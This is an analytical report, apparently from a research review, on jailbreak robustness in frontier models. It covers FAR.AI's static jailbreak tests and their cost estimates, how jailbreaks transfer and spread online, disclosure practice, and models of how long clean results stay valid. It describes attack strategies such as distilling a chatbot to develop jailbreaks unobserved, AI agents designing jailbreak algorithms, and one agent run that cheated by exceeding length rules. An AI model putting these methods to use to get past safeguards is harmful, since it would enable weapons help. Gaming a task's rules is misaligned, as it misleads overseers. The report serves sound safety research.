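The headline claim also changed. In June, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September, it said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, meaning one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use against a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that took experts two weeks to develop would disprove the June claim but might be consistent with the September one. The Fable 5.1 card separately reports that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but that finding is based on about 74 hours of work by one organisation.

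Anthropic's finding that the two models are comparably robust covers only cyber misuse. Franco had a higher success rate against Fable 5.1, which is a reason not to extend that finding to other kinds of harm, although he used a different attacking model.

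## Publicly known jailbreaks: how they spread and carry over to other models

FAR.AI's July 2026 test, which found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, tried the same attacks on models from four companies. Two models resisted every attack, but the attacks succeeded hundreds of times against the other two. Most of the techniques were already public, so anyone with time to search could use them. The value of a clean result therefore depends partly on how easily jailbreaks spread between people and carry over between models.

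### The July test and its costs

Timm and colleagues built 1,500 combinations from their 67 techniques and wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Testing every combination on every request was impractical, so they screened the combinations in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of 24 new ones. They tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal.

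| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks found | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak in the random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of a first jailbreak: chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
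| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are plain averages, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated how much an attacker would spend before confirming a first one:

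cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *D*

Here *c* is the average price of trying one combination on one request. The attacker first tests each combination on eight requests. A share *s* of the combinations do well enough to continue to a second test, which brings the total to 103 requests, enough to confirm a high success rate. *N* is the number of combinations and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries *N*/*W* combinations, on average, before one passes. *D* is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if they resemble each other, because a cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find by chance than the same number of dissimilar ones. If each try costs five cents, a tenth of combinations pass the first test, one in 50 passes both and none are duplicates, the first jailbreak costs about $44.

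The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends a good deal on the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, apparently a plain average for that domain. The fuller estimate is $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded. Both methods leave out labour and assume the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit.

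When the search found nothing, *W* was zero and the formula gave an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3 instead. They chose 3 because if three successes were expected, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The resulting $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak by this kind of random search. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so it mostly reflects how much FAR.AI searched and doesn't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol. The launch post is also wrong to suggest that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, since the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for biology.

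### Limits of a static test

A random search with no successes in 1,000 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If the sample was representative, the random search alone can't rule out that about 300,000 of them are universal jailbreaks. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The 500 expert combinations also failed against Fable 5 and Sol.

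The grading may have hidden some successes. Timm and colleagues had people check 600 of the automatic grader's decisions. The grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every biology jailbreak, one that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten biology jailbreaks reached the bar on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the grader may have missed universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where none were found.

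Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect how the models rank, because the error rates were similar across models. But they could compare miss rates only for Grok and Gemini. The 200 checked answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no real jailbreak, so nobody knows how often the grader would miss one in their answers.

The more important limit is that the attacks never adapted to the model's answers, and even those with a second message used wording fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods are the most effective against the strongest safeguards, where static attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't contradict the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found before launch, and it isn't evidence that skilled attackers would now fail.

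An adaptive test might also have ranked the models differently. Cisco found that the 15 models it tested ranked differently under multi-turn attacks than under single-turn ones.

Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) as evidence that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it for protection.

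### Measuring transfer

All four models faced the same combinations, so the test also gives some evidence about transfer. The counts of universal combinations for Grok 4.5 (385) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (231) add up to 616, so at least 116 of the 500 expert combinations must have been universal against both models, though perhaps in different domains. Someone who assembles known techniques can therefore often break two companies' products with the same text. The overlap doesn't show that attacks built for one model carry over to another, because the expert hadn't optimised the combinations for any particular model.

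*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that a jailbreak prompt made for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 also got an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, a model 560 times smaller.

A single success with a known jailbreak on a second model is weak evidence that the jailbreak carries over unless the researcher also asks that model the question directly, because it might have answered anyway. In *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the most effective prompt collected online succeeded 93.9% of the time on Dolly, an early open model. But Dolly answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so the prompt added only about eight percentage points.

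Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured transfer more systematically. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, collected ten answers to each of the 10,329 prompts from 20 open models, and had an AI judge score every answer from 0 to 1. They then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (its average score over the ten answers) predicted its success on another, which they defined as at least one of the ten answers scoring 0.5 or higher. They report this as AUROC, a statistic that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

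AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicts whether it works on the second, not how many prompts work. If only 20 of the 10,329 prompts worked on a well-guarded second model, and they were the 20 strongest on the first, the AUROC would be 1 but the success rate would be only 0.2%. A developer wants to know the success rate, but an attacker can use the ranking to decide which few prompts to try first.

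### Why some jailbreaks transfer and others fail

Angell and colleagues suspected that two models share weaknesses when they represent text in similar ways. To measure this, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and listed, for every prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

|*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|,

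the pairs that both models have as a share of the pairs that either has. No two highly similar models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar models also had strong transfer, so a developer can't assume that an unusual design gives protection. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues changed the models' similarity directly. They trained one model on a second model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with refusals the first model had written itself. Afterwards, the two models represented text more similarly, and jailbreaks developed on the first worked better on the second. An attacker could in principle train a model on ordinary answers from a commercial chatbot in the same way, then develop jailbreaks on it without alerting the chatbot's provider.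 The experiment used open models with at most 27 billion parameters and no external classifiers, so the gain against a commercial product may be smaller.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* cites a related explanation from image recognition, where earlier researchers found that different models tend to learn the same fragile features, so an attack that exploits such a feature in one model has a good chance of working on another.

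The transfer of jailbreaks between language models became a practical concern in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues found that some GCG strings computed on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. In a large public competition to attack AI agents, reported in 2025, attacks that broke one agent often broke others.

Image jailbreaks have transferred less well. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make images that would jailbreak many models that read both images and text, but an image made for one model mostly failed on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) attributes such failures to differences in how models arrange their internal representations. An attack tuned to one model's representations tends to fail on other models, whereas an attack made of words can transfer because every model receives the same words. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks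 transfer most reliably between models with similar representations.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also called transfer a major vulnerability because, in October 2025, no black-box method could generate universal jailbreaks for large commercial models. UK AISI's automated search later showed that a black-box method could, but attackers who practise on a downloaded model still have the advantage that nobody monitors their attempts.

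Classifiers can also stop a jailbreak from transferring. A jailbreak developed on an open model has only had to overcome that model's refusals, and it may contain text that a separate classifier blocks. This may be why none of FAR.AI's combinations carried over to Fable 5 or Sol, although the test can't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of refusal training.

### From private discovery to ready-made tool

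Shen and colleagues made the most detailed study of how jailbreaks spread among users. They collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, six servers of the chat service Discord, three websites and two public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 accounts shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36.

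A private jailbreak is useful only to its inventor and a few friends. Finding one takes patience and some feel for how the model reacts, and some attackers save a working one for later. On Discord, people asked each other not to repost prompts in public, to keep developers from noticing them. One family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

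Once someone posts a jailbreak publicly, others only have to copy it and replace the question with their own. They may still need to try several, because many posted jailbreaks don't work, and commenters have often argued about which ones do.

Collections save users much of that sorting. JailbreakChat let users vote on how well each prompt worked, and a browser extension called AIPRM added prompts, including a few jailbreaks, to the chatbot's interface. Prompts reached such websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. A red team that takes its fixed list from public collections may therefore be weeks or months behind the attackers it is trying to imitate.

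In the last stage, someone packages the jailbreak with a model, and the user types a question without seeing the jailbreak. Shen and colleagues saw this begin on prompt-sharing websites in late 2023, when those websites became the source of more than three quarters of new jailbreaks. Programs can also write or assemble the attacks. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people wrote jailbreaks, and the researchers then built a prototype that generated them automatically. FAR.AI's toolkit goes further by combining techniques and testing the results on a model.

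Jailbreaks written by experts can go through the same stages. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers who had attacked real products. Each consists of a template, sometimes with a cipher, and anyone who receives it can apply it without an AI model.

### How long shared jailbreaks circulate

Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 jailbreak prompts by similarity into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources over 42 days, while the 11 larger ones appeared on seven sources over 208 days. The family built around "DAN", a character supposedly free of the chatbot's rules, circulated from January to October 2023.

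Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further and last longer. This is plausible, but part of the difference arises because a family with more prompts is likely to have a longer gap between its first and last dates, even if none of the prompts works. The dates also record when people posted the prompts, not when the prompts stopped working. One highly effective jailbreak stayed online for over 240 days, but Shen and colleagues measured its success on fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so their results don't show how long it worked on the live product.

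Later data is less direct. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed a public collection of 2.2 million chatbot conversations. By several measures, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversation and didn't become more complex over time. Toxic answers from the chatbots fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users don't get past a certain level of sophistication, while defences keep improving.

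That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's and the chatbot's text as toxic. This measure would count an exchange of insults but not a polite request for help with a pathogen. The trend over time also comes from a single dataset. The main change happened in 2023, so the finding is older than its 2025 publication date suggests.

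*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that 228 of them, roughly a quarter, had tried to jailbreak a chatbot (the paper's percentages imply a sample of about 900). They wanted to explore its limits, to be entertained or to get information it had refused to give. Most people who try this are probably harmless, but there are many of them, and others can copy the jailbreaks they find.

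Some of those others intend harm. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can use chatbots to design explosive devices and plan attacks. Such training can spread techniques without leaving any trace on Reddit or a prompt website.

### Training against published jailbreaks

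Publication also helps defenders, because a developer can train a model or classifier on a jailbreak only after learning of it. Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreaks they had collected succeeded less than 10% of the time against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard against them without announcing it.

OpenAI's fix gave only narrow protection. The most effective prompts still succeeded 47.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 77.8% when Shen and colleagues changed 5% of the words and to 85.7% when they changed 10%. A test that used only the original wording would have overstated how well the fix worked.

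Developers with enough resources now seem to do better. FAR.AI had reworded most of the public prompts, so Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have blocked its combinations just by memorising the original texts. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

Publishing jailbreaks evidently doesn't help every developer equally. The same public techniques were available to xAI and Google, and their models still had hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A published technique tends to become less useful only against companies that train on it. Attackers can move to a less guarded model, so a clean result for Fable 5 does little to limit the harm if that model can give equally good help.

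Under version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered form of the jailbreaks it lists should reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Developers can meet the standard with methods that competitors already use, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, adding independent filters for requests and answers, and testing combinations of jailbreaks. Because the list leaves out adaptive attacks, passing is only modest evidence that safeguards are strong, though failing is strong evidence that they are weak.

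The standard may also become easier to pass without the models becoming much safer. FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, so developers can now train on the 67 techniques. A better score in a later test might reflect that training more than any improvement against other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks develop. It could also keep some techniques secret from developers until after each test and report those results separately.

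### The dispute over disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find a serious jailbreak often have no good option for disclosing it. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

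OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Both companies grade the reports themselves, by criteria the researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company has reason to judge its own safeguards leniently, because admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts its reputation.

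Releasing a jailbreak before it is fixed can give many people dangerous help at once, which is the argument for secrecy. Creo and colleagues worry more broadly that researchers who publish sophisticated attacks will give ordinary users methods those users would never have invented. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the danger of early release but object to silence without a time limit. Their objection is stronger when a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, because a researcher who reports it to one company may not be allowed to warn the others.

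They recommend the practice that software security developed decades ago. Researchers could warn governments and other affected companies immediately, but would otherwise keep quiet for a limited period while companies fix the problem. They could then describe their work in general terms. Eventually, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer. It would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes comparisons of them, so he has a professional interest in more openness.

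The comparison with software holds only if developers can fix jailbreaks in a reasonable time. Google has argued that they can't, because such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The 2023 experiment with reworded prompts supports Google's caution, while the July results for Fable 5 and Sol suggest that good defences can cover many variations. A developer could settle the question for each jailbreak by having outsiders reword it before the embargo ends. Publishing a general description is fairly safe if the new versions fail, but if they succeed, the fix covers only the original wording.

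Withholding details also works better for some jailbreaks than for others. UK AISI's automated search was hard to copy without the code, but a short description may be enough to reproduce a jailbreak assembled from familiar tricks. FAR.AI estimates in its launch post that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks by searching for about fifteen minutes, so keeping the exact combination secret does little to delay attackers.

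Anthropic has moved partway towards the researchers' position. After the suspension of Fable 5, it opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme doesn't pay researchers, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

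Secrecy also makes it harder to judge test results that show no jailbreaks. If a company forbids its testers to disclose what they find, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has found a jailbreak since the last published test. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them, without revealing how they worked.

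## How long clean results lasted, and how to set a validity period

In each of the five cases below, someone contradicted a reassuring result, or showed how little it covered, within about a month. These intervals mostly depend on how soon somebody ran a better test, so averaging them doesn't give a validity period. A validity period has to come from a model with stated assumptions, and there is still little data for such models.

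### The five cases side by side

Circuit Breakers represents the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, because its history is the best dated.

| Case | First evidence | Contrary finding | Time between | What had changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | June 2024: nine automated attacks, low success rates | July 2024 | About a month | Method: outsiders modified one of the same attacks | The scores for the original attacks |
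| Constitutional Classifiers, practical version | Announced 3 February 2025: 10,000 automated prompts | By 10 February 2025 | A week | Effort: about 3,700 hours of work by people | Jailbreaks were still hard for people to find |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026: OpenAI's own assessment | Around the release, after six hours of expert work | None measurable | Testers, and then the system, which OpenAI updated | Unknown |
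| GPT-5.6 | By 9 July 2026: over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search | Before the same date, in every round of UK AISI's tests | None, because the tests overlapped | Access and skill, and the system between rounds | The fix for the best jailbreak from OpenAI's own search |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026: over 1,100 listed hours, mostly on another model | 12 June 2026 | Three days | The task: revealing flaws while repairing code | No known universal jailbreak |

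None of these intervals measures how quickly the evidence went out of date. In OpenAI's two cases, the contrary finding came before or around the launch, and in the other three, the attacks were probably already feasible on the day of the original test. The closest example of evidence ageing is UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which came more than nine months after the public demonstration but was against a later system.

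The cases differ most in what the attackers needed. The Fable 5 bypass took ordinary access and little skill, bypassing the Constitutional Classifiers took volunteers thousands of hours, and the testers of GPT-5.6 had inside information. The cases also differ in how much of the original claim failed. For GPT-5.5, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much failed, because UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration, as The Decoder reported.

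It is disputed whether anything failed in the case of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, in a passage from The Atlantic that Willison reproduces on his blog, called the reported behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. On her reading, the clean result still held when Anthropic replaced the classifier on 1 July, so it lasted at least three weeks rather than three days.

A later clean result is also hard to interpret. Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June 2026, about two months after its release, and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's updates may explain this, but it may also be because the study used static attacks, which are weaker than anything UK AISI's experts would have used.

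### Why the intervals mislead

Researchers write up the defences they break, but a team that attacks a safeguard for a month without breaking it has little to publish. A collection of cases like this one therefore leaves out most of the results that lasted. For example, suppose safeguards break at random at an average rate of 5% a month, which gives them a mean life of 20 months, and someone watches a large group of them for one year. About 45% break within the year, after 5.4 months on average. Anyone who looked only at those would underestimate the mean life almost fourfold.

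Unpublished breaks, by contrast, make safeguards seem to last longer than they did. UK AISI attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers on 27 November 2025 and published in February 2026, so for more than two months an outsider would have counted them as unbroken. That delay was responsible and had a known end, but criminals have no reason to publish, and researchers who sign non-disclosure agreements may never be allowed to.

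Patches can also bias estimates of how long clean results last. If a developer replaces a safeguard three weeks after a clean test, we know only that the result lasted at least three weeks. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and they usually count the three weeks without assuming anything about what would have happened next. This works only if the timing of the patch is unrelated to how close the safeguard was to failing. But developers often patch because they have privately learned of a jailbreak, so an outsider who assumes the safeguard was still working when it was replaced will overestimate its durability.

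### A constant rate of contrary findings

The simplest model assumes that findings serious enough to invalidate a clean result arrive at a constant average rate of *r* per month, independently of one another and of the result's age. The probability that a result is still valid after *t* months is then

*V*(*t*) = exp(−*rt*).

The estimate of *r* is the number of invalidating findings divided by the total time testers observed the systems. In an invented example, testers follow eight systems for five months each and record two such findings. Two findings in 40 system-months give *r* = 0.05 per month. The half-life is then ln 2 / *r*, or 13.9 months, but validity falls to 90% after −ln(0.9) / *r*, or 2.1 months.

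A validity period should be shorter than the half-life, because by then the result is as likely to be invalid as valid. Someone relying on a safeguard against biological weapons would want much better odds. The table uses several invented values for the number of findings.

| Findings in 40 system-months | Monthly rate *r* | Months until 95% validity | Months until 90% validity | Half-life in months |
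|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Two findings are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.006 to 0.18 a month, which puts the time until validity falls to 90% between 18 days and 17 months. Even with no findings in 40 system-months, the rate could still be as high as 0.075 a month, and a cautious developer could claim 90% validity for only 1.4 months. Claiming it for a full year would take about 340 system-months without a finding, or 28 systems watched for a year each.

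The model so far takes for granted that the result was sound on the first day, which the five cases give good reason to doubt. If *v*₀ is the probability that the original test was strong enough, the formula becomes

*V*(*t*) = *v*₀ · exp(−*rt*).

With *v*₀ = 0.95 and *r* = 0.05, validity falls to 90% after 1.1 months instead of 2.1. If *v*₀ is below 0.9, validity doesn't meet a 90% standard even immediately after the test. For most published robustness results, uncertainty about *v*₀ probably matters more than uncertainty about *r*.

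### A falling cost of attack

Another approach ignores individual findings and follows the price of a successful attack. Suppose that breaking a fixed system costs *C* today and that the cost halves every *d* months. It falls to an attacker's budget *B* after

*t* = *d* · log₂(*C* / *B*).

FAR.AI's July 2026 test gives a starting cost of $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attacker has $1,000 and the cost halves every six months, the result lasts 23 months. The budget and the halving time are both invented, and the answer is sensitive to each.

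| Attacker's budget | Cost halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 21.4 months | 42.9 months | 85.8 months |
| $1,000 | 11.5 months | 23.0 months | 45.9 months |
| $5,000 | 4.5 months | 9.0 months | 18.1 months |
| $10,000 | 1.5 months | 3.0 months | 6.1 months |

The $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of a random search through static attacks. The real cost could be far higher, which would make the periods in the table too short, but a better method of attack could be far cheaper, which would make them too long. For example, UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers needed only $330 of queries once specialists had developed it. The starting cost should therefore be that of the cheapest known method, including labour for the first attacker but not for later ones.

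There is also little reason to expect the cost of an attack to fall smoothly. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for a "blind" attacker, who skips the short screening test and runs the full one on every combination. For a cyber jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the blind attacker would spend about $6,200 and the one who screens $581. Screening therefore cuts the cost about tenfold without a new jailbreak. If costs halved every six months, the same reduction would take about 20 months.

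The cost model is still useful because developers must specify the attacker to use it. A developer might reasonably treat a clean result as valid for a year against a teenager with $1,000 and for six weeks against a group with $10,000.

### Is the rate constant?

The best long record of how quickly others discover a secret weakness comes from ordinary software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws for which the vendor had released no fix. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw. The data came from a single private source and covered 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown at the end of that period.

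The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. With a mean life of 6.9 years, the constant-rate model predicts that a quarter will be gone after 2.0 years and three quarters after 9.6. The later prediction fits very well, but the earlier one is half a year too late, because more flaws had short lives than a constant rate would produce. Ablon and Bogart also saw signs that the rate had changed over the period, with flaws found after 2008 becoming known faster than older ones.

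Early breaks are what one would expect when some safeguards are much easier to break than others. If half the safeguards in a group break at a rate of 0.2 a month and half at 0.01, the average rate starts at 0.105. After a year most of the weak ones have broken, and the average rate among the rest is about 0.028, although no safeguard has improved. Real safeguards are at least that varied. Davies of UK AISI reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer should therefore estimate separate rates for different kinds of system, and be most doubtful of a clean result in the first weeks after release.

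A clean result can fail much sooner than 6.9 years, because Ablon and Bogart measured how long one particular flaw stays secret, and a clean result fails when somebody finds any flaw. If a system has 20 independent flaws, each with a mean life of 6.9 years, someone will find the first after about four months on average.

Software flaws may also outlive jailbreaks for practical reasons. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the program, but has to send a jailbreak for a commercial chatbot through the developer's servers. AI companies also replace their models every few months. But a software patch usually removes the flaw, while a fix for a jailbreak may block one wording and miss others based on the same idea.

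The constant-rate model also assumes that findings are independent, but one good method can produce several. UK AISI's automated search beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers in the same month. Counting that as two independent findings would overstate the evidence about the rate.

### AI systems that design attacks

Attackers' tools are also improving, which should raise the rate for any system that stays the same. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, designed attack algorithms. Each agent started with 33 published methods, their scores and a fixed computing budget. It then repeatedly proposed a variation, wrote the code, ran it and read the result, without a person directing each step. This produced an algorithm that can search for jailbreaks, rather than a single jailbreak.

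One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that OpenAI released for others to use as a classifier. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 new requests about CBRN weapons. The best published method got 48% of these past the classifier. Two separate runs of 100 experiments produced algorithms that got 75% and 80% past it. The two algorithms were quite different, so the results are less likely to be luck.

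In another experiment, the agents practised on a task with no harmful content, making small models produce random strings of text. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best ones succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. Success only required the model to output one chosen word, but the agents had never practised on this model or this task.

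This evidence has limits when applied to commercial chatbots. The algorithms need white-box access, and *Claudini* reports no step change in the strength of jailbreaks. Most of the progress came from recombining known ideas and adjusting their settings. The error Opus 4.6 was trying to minimise ended at 0.12 when it started with 33 published methods, but at 2.12 when it started with only one, even though it could search the internet. One run also began to cheat after it ran out of honest improvements, for instance by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed.

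Recombination alone still matters when setting a validity period. A red team that ran all 33 published methods against the OpenAI classifier would have reported 48%, when anyone willing to run 100 experiments could have reached 80%. That gap is mostly a weakness of the test. But agents will derive more from the published methods as they improve, so the best available attack can get stronger even in a month when nobody publishes anything.

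In FAR.AI's July test, the expert's combinations worked across more domains than the random ones. Discussing why on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said he thinks people are still better than automated search at telling a pattern that will generalise from one that worked only once.

### Stronger attackers and older targets

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the attacking model's ability matters. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 others with four methods that imitate human persuasion, which gave more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

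An attacker model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Against a given target, success depended on the capability gap between the two models and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The success rate *p* follows an S-shaped curve as the gap changes, and its log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), change linearly with the gap.

With a curve of that shape, a small early rise in attack success can be followed by much larger ones. Suppose a system starts with an attack success rate of 2% and each new generation of attacking models adds 1 to the log-odds (both figures are invented). The rate rises to 5%, then 13%, 29% and 53%. The safeguard would still look sound after one generation, and a developer who extrapolated from that first rise in a straight line would badly underestimate the later rates.

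Panfilov and colleagues conclude that each new model release raises the risk to systems already in use, because attackers can switch to the newer model while the target's ability stays fixed. They also found that four early Llama models were much more robust than their ability would predict, which they take as a sign that heavy safety training can prolong a system's useful life.

Panfilov and colleagues' results fit poorly with UK AISI's, which show almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. The most likely explanation is that the two used different kinds of attacker. Panfilov and colleagues used models that were often less capable than their targets, so the targets' ability could protect them. UK AISI used experts, for whom the quality of the safeguards was probably the main obstacle. Panfilov and colleagues also left out the four Llama models when they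 fitted the trend for targets.

A model's strength as an attacker also depends on more than its general ability. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that jailbreaks written by LLaDA 8B, a small model that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, succeeded on 53% of harmful goals against GPT-5. The next best automated method succeeded on 13%. Someone who shortened validity periods only when a more capable general model came out would have missed this.

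### Saving jailbreaks for stronger models

All these estimates depend on the attacks that people reveal. In 2026, the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argued that the strongest attackers may be holding theirs back. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, and the same jailbreak might be more useful on a later, more capable model. OpenAI, for example, judges GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warns that this may change, so a criminal with a working jailbreak might wait.

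The essay turns this into a small model. Let *h* be the half-life of an unused jailbreak and *k* the time in which AI capability doubles, both in months. The chance that the jailbreak still works after a delay of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/*h*). The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak, which is worth one unit today. The expected value of waiting is therefore

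*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) · (1 + Δ/*k*).

Waiting another month raises the value by a proportion of about 1/(*k* + Δ) and costs a proportion of about ln 2 / *h* in lost chances. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, which gives a best delay of

Δ* = *h* / ln 2 − *k*, or zero if that is negative.

The essay takes *k* = 4.3 months from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. With an assumed half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and is worth four times as much if it does, so its expected value is 1.9 times its value today.

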